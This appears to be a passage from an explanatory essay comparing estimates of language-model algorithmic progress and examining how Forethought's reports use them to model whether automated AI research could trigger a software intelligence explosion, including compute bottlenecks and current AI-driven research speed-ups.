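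Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated progress without such a formula. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, and by a factor of 57 per year as a weighted average.

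This is the speed of catching up with a capability that already exists. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier because a later developer knows the goal is reachable and can train on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. If one developer spends 10²⁶ operations on a model and another matches it with 10²⁴ by learning from its output, the catch-up gain is a hundredfold, but the second figure leaves out the compute used to produce the first model. The first developer can't get ahead this way, because no stronger model exists to learn from. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, while Scher kept them because later developers do have that help.

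Scher's weighted average depends heavily on one capability level, where the fitted rate was 30,000 times a year. The rate was that high partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached the level with a great deal of compute about a week before a model that used far less. Without that level, the average drops from 57 times a year to about 25. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected to the wide spread of results. Shah also argued that newer models score well partly because developers train for the benchmarks, and because reasoning models use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Shah still agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

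### What the price of answers adds

Prices provide a check that doesn't require an estimate of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used, which matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

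Some of that decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so providers have little room for a large mark-up. The researchers then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline by a factor of about 3 a year.

That number is similar to the 2024 estimate, but it measures the cost of running a model. A developer can make a small model cheap to run by training it for longer or by distilling a large one, and both use more compute during development. The rate also varied with the difficulty of the target. For all models, before any adjustment, the price of reaching the highest band of scores on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of 1.7. Meanwhile, the cost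 of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

### Whether similar figures agree

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines three estimates of algorithmic progress that appear to confirm one another independently: the 2024 study's halving time, the price-based figure of 3 times a year, and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It attributes the first mainly to the growing benefit of a single switch to transformers, and the second mainly to distillation. Amodei's guess may involve double counting. For example, when a developer buys more chips, the share of its capacity in use might drop from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. Treating that repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while also treating all the new chips as extra compute, counts the same improvement twice.

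The essay also tests its account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. Training nanochat costs about $73, against $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving to hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to data. The last three factors are guesses. Together they make a 100-fold saving, or about 1.9 times a year, which is another case of slow progress at small scale.

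| Estimate | Measure of performance | What counts as progress | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Perplexity | Pre-training methods and data | 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss | Pre-training methods, without data | 2.1×, extrapolated |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks | Pre-training methods and data in small models | 1.57× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks | Pre-training and some post-training at the frontier | 6× (1–50×) |
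| Scher | Ten benchmarks | Catch-up, including post-training and distillation | 16–57× |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Three benchmarks | Lower running costs, including distillation | 3× |

Ho gives the agreement more weight, arguing in Epoch AI's review that different approaches would be unlikely to all give several times a year by coincidence. His best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. But the approaches are not fully independent. Both benchmark studies of training efficiency use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so errors in those estimates would affect both. The table also gives little reason to single out 3 times a year, since two of the rows near that value measure different things and the experiments gave lower values.

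*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), the newest attempt to combine the evidence, gives half the weight to the price-based estimate and a sixth each to the 2024 study, the nine-month estimate from image recognition, and the part of the MIT reconstruction that doesn't depend on scale. The combined estimate is about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

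The last of those inputs is only 1.09 times a year, because Tadepalli leaves out the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. Tillman also used an earlier version of the MIT results, but kept both changes and estimated the gain from them if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations from 2017 to 2025. The result is a halving time of about 13 months, or 1.9 times a year. Nearly all of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer, which developers can make only once.

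## How Forethought's models use the rate

Two Forethought reports from 2025 examine what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI researchers. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call such systems ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). They define a software intelligence explosion as progress that keeps accelerating after that point without additional hardware.

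For language models, Forethought uses the first version of the 2024 study, in which training efficiency doubles about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. It gives this figure more weight than those for image recognition, translation or games, because ASARA is more likely to grow out of language models and because the study used more data. It considers eight months conservative, since the figure leaves out post-training. The cost of running a model of fixed quality had halved faster, roughly every four months, but some of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on about six months for both training and running, midway between the two figures and equal to a fourfold gain each year. The revised study, with a much wider interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, had come out three months earlier.

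### From a doubling time to r

A small example from their report shows how progress can fizzle or foom. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, so progress is speeding up.

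Eth and Davidson define the returns to software R&D, r, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. When both quantities grow steadily, r is the doubling time of research input divided by the doubling time of software.

If research input doubles every year, as in the earlier illustration, an eight-month halving time gives an r of 1.5. The ends of the revised interval, rounded to 2 and 22 months, give r values of 6 and 0.55. The threshold of 1 lies well inside that range, so the 2024 estimate alone isn't enough to tell whether progress would accelerate.

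Eth and Davidson base their estimate of r mainly on an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, not on the eight-month figure. That analysis gave 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. They add that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggested r was at least as high for language models. They then allow for post-training and new capabilities, each of which might double r, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, if hardware stays constant and nobody acts to slow progress.

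Epoch AI's own work on r led it to a more cautious conclusion. Its best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers measure the gain from each update and record how many tests they run. Those data give an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1. For image recognition and three other fields, the researchers had only a single average growth rate. The median estimates of r for all four fields were above 1, but Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight.

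### How the second report gets to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates such an explosion. Its value of r also starts from image recognition.

| Adjustment | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Efficient training also yields more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
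| × 1.45 | Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Down by a quarter | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers could no longer look for easy gains at ever larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Software will have used up some of its easy gains before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The fraction 9/16 is the ratio of the two halving times for image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted curve gives nine months, while Hernandez and Brown, who held the target performance fixed, found 16 months. For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that software is a factor of 10¹⁰ away from its limits and that r falls steadily to zero as it approaches them, so each tenfold gain lowers r by 0.17. Epoch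 AI's rate for language-model pre-training is roughly one tenfold gain every two years, and Davidson and Houlden allow for three such gains by 2030.

The language-model rate affects r only here. Unexpectedly, a slower rate raises r, because it uses up fewer of the easy gains by 2030. With a halving time of 22 months, a tenfold gain takes about six years instead of two, and r would be about 1.5. If Forethought had started from language models instead of image recognition, the same slow rate would have lowered r.

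The result is also sensitive to individual adjustments, because most of them multiply. Davidson and Houlden let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with equal probability for equal ratios, which gives a 58% chance that it is above 1. Without the doubling for capabilities, the median would be 0.6, and the same spread would give a 27% chance. They also check the case where they count only improvements in how efficiently models run and ignore capabilities. They get an r of 1 to 2 and conclude that a value above 1 is still fairly likely. But that check leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together cut r by 70% and would lower the range to about 0.3–0.6.

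### The simulation

The eight-month figure affects the starting speed more directly. Davidson and Houlden take Epoch AI's estimate of eight or nine months, shorten it to six to allow for post-training, and then halve it to three. They halve it to change units, because they measure software by the amount of research labour it provides, which more than doubles when training efficiency doubles. They doubled r for the same reason.

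They define ASARA as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Using surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, they estimate that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling takes three-eighths of a month, or about 11 days. After that, each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

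times as long as the last. The constant p reflects how much extra labour raises the pace of research, given that researchers duplicate one another's work and share a fixed amount of compute. At p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, the factor is 0.966, so each doubling is 3.4% shorter than the one before, and the pace itself doubles only after 20 doublings. Eth and Davidson's simpler examples ignore these frictions, which amounts to setting p to 1. The factor would then be 0.89.

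As in the last adjustment to r, returns decline as software approaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden place 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond ASARA. Their estimate is partly a guess about how much better than humans a machine could learn. When r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits, so progress speeds up at first and then slows down.

Starting from a doubling time of eight months instead of three would make every doubling take 2.7 times as long, but would not affect whether the doublings get shorter. It would also change the unit used for the results, which is a year of progress at the recent pace. The table shows both effects for an eightfold initial speed-up, with r held at 1.2 and no limits.

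| Recent doubling time | First doubling after ASARA | Ten doublings | Six years of software progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 days | 3.2 months | 6.2 months (24 doublings) |
| 8 months | 1 month | 8.6 months | 7.9 months (9 doublings) |

A thousandfold improvement takes more than five months longer with the slower start. But six years' worth of progress takes less than two months longer, because at the slower rate it is a much smaller improvement.

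Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. They attribute half of overall AI progress to compute, which is fixed in the simulation, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

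### Progress without more compute

Both reports estimate r from the growth in the number of researchers, but researchers also had more and more compute. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let people try more complex ideas. If so, software might improve much more slowly once hardware stops growing.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count both labour and compute as inputs to research. They estimate that staff and chips at the leading companies each grow about threefold a year. In the 2024 study, algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1 when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, the return is multiplied by labour's share in producing research.

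Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a labour share of one half. If compute for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, their adjustment for compute should have reduced r from 4 to 2, not 3, and the final value would have been about 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most informative experiments are close in size to the largest models, which also grew, so extra compute did not let researchers run more of these experiments. They also expect post-training to depend less on large experiments.

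Eth and Davidson give further reasons to think that fixed compute would allow a lot of progress. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can replace large ones. Abundant AI researchers could also design experiments better, find bugs before running them and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear.

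A stronger version of the objection holds that fixed compute limits the pace of research, however much labour there is. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines this using a standard economic formula in which ρ measures how well one input can replace another. If labour and compute start out equally important and ρ is negative, unlimited labour speeds up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). An estimate of ρ from American manufacturing, −0.4, gives a limit of about 6 times. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at zero there is no limit.

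Davidson thinks the manufacturing estimates are a poor guide. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while automated research could multiply labour by many factors of ten. They also describe what happens when a factory gets more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. Davidson considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, and in that range compute makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least that much within a year on fixed hardware.

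A commenter on the post criticised the formula itself. It treats labour and compute symmetrically, so too little labour should limit progress just as too little compute does. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by three or four. If neither could replace the other, the shortage of labour should have made most of the extra compute useless.

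In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. In their baseline model, it does so easily. Their second model accounts for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as the largest models grow. In that model, labour can hardly replace compute at all, so adding researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing. The data on wages and research compute are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

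Davidson responds to the second model by pointing out that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument if progress was steady, but the 2024 study had too little data to detect a moderate change in the rate of progress.

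### Gains that depend on scale

Fixed hardware poses a separate problem if an innovation's benefit grows with compute, as the MIT experiments suggest the transformer's did. With constant compute, such an innovation would keep its existing advantage, but that advantage would stop growing.

The 9/16 adjustment already allows for some of this. But it comes from image recognition, and the two studies behind it differ in more than whether scale was fixed. The compute needed to reach Hernandez and Brown's target also fell over time, so they were measuring progress at a shrinking scale. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and suggest that progress at a truly fixed scale might be slightly faster.

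Estimates for language models suggest an adjustment of similar size. Tillman's halving time at constant compute was about 13 months, compared with eight in the 2024 study. The ratio of the two rates is 0.62, close to 9/16. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the MIT results as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The ratio in doublings per year is 0.44, which would lower the final r to about 0.9.

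Nearly all of Tillman's gain came from adopting the transformer, so the harder question is where the next large gain would come from. An AI company with fixed hardware would still have an enormous amount of it and could benefit immediately from a new design that needed great scale, but someone would have to find that design first. Josephson (2025), in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and test. If that holds, small experiments would miss the most important innovations, and the compute and scale objections would strengthen each other.

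### The time it takes to train a model

Training a leading model takes months, and automated researchers would have to wait for each new generation. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Progress would accelerate more slowly, however, because those gains couldn't also go into better models. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the probabilities barely changed.

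Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this reply depends on how short each cycle of improvement can get. Growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the time for each cycle shrinks towards zero. If a cycle can't get shorter than a week, for example, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite in a finite time. Ord expects a period of such growth to end once developers can no longer shorten the cycle.

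### AI's effect on AI research in 2026

Both Forethought reports concentrate on what happens after full automation. Before then, the tasks that only people can do slow the rest. Tadepalli models this earlier stage by assuming that better AI produces more research from the same compute and reduces the share of tasks that need a human.

Cunningham and colleagues collected the evidence on how much AI already speeds up research. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives a self-reported gain of about 4 times. In another report, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merged code is a poor measure of research progress, and people may misjudge their own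 productivity, but the trend is clearly upward.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare this with what acceleration would require. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. With a return to research of 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

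The 15% threshold depends on the threefold rate from the 2024 study. With the same growth in research inputs, Patel and Han's 1.57 times a year would raise it to 37%, and Anson Ho's 2026 best guess of 10 times a year, which includes post-training, would lower it to 7%. At a rate of about 6.5 times a year, the threshold would equal the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.
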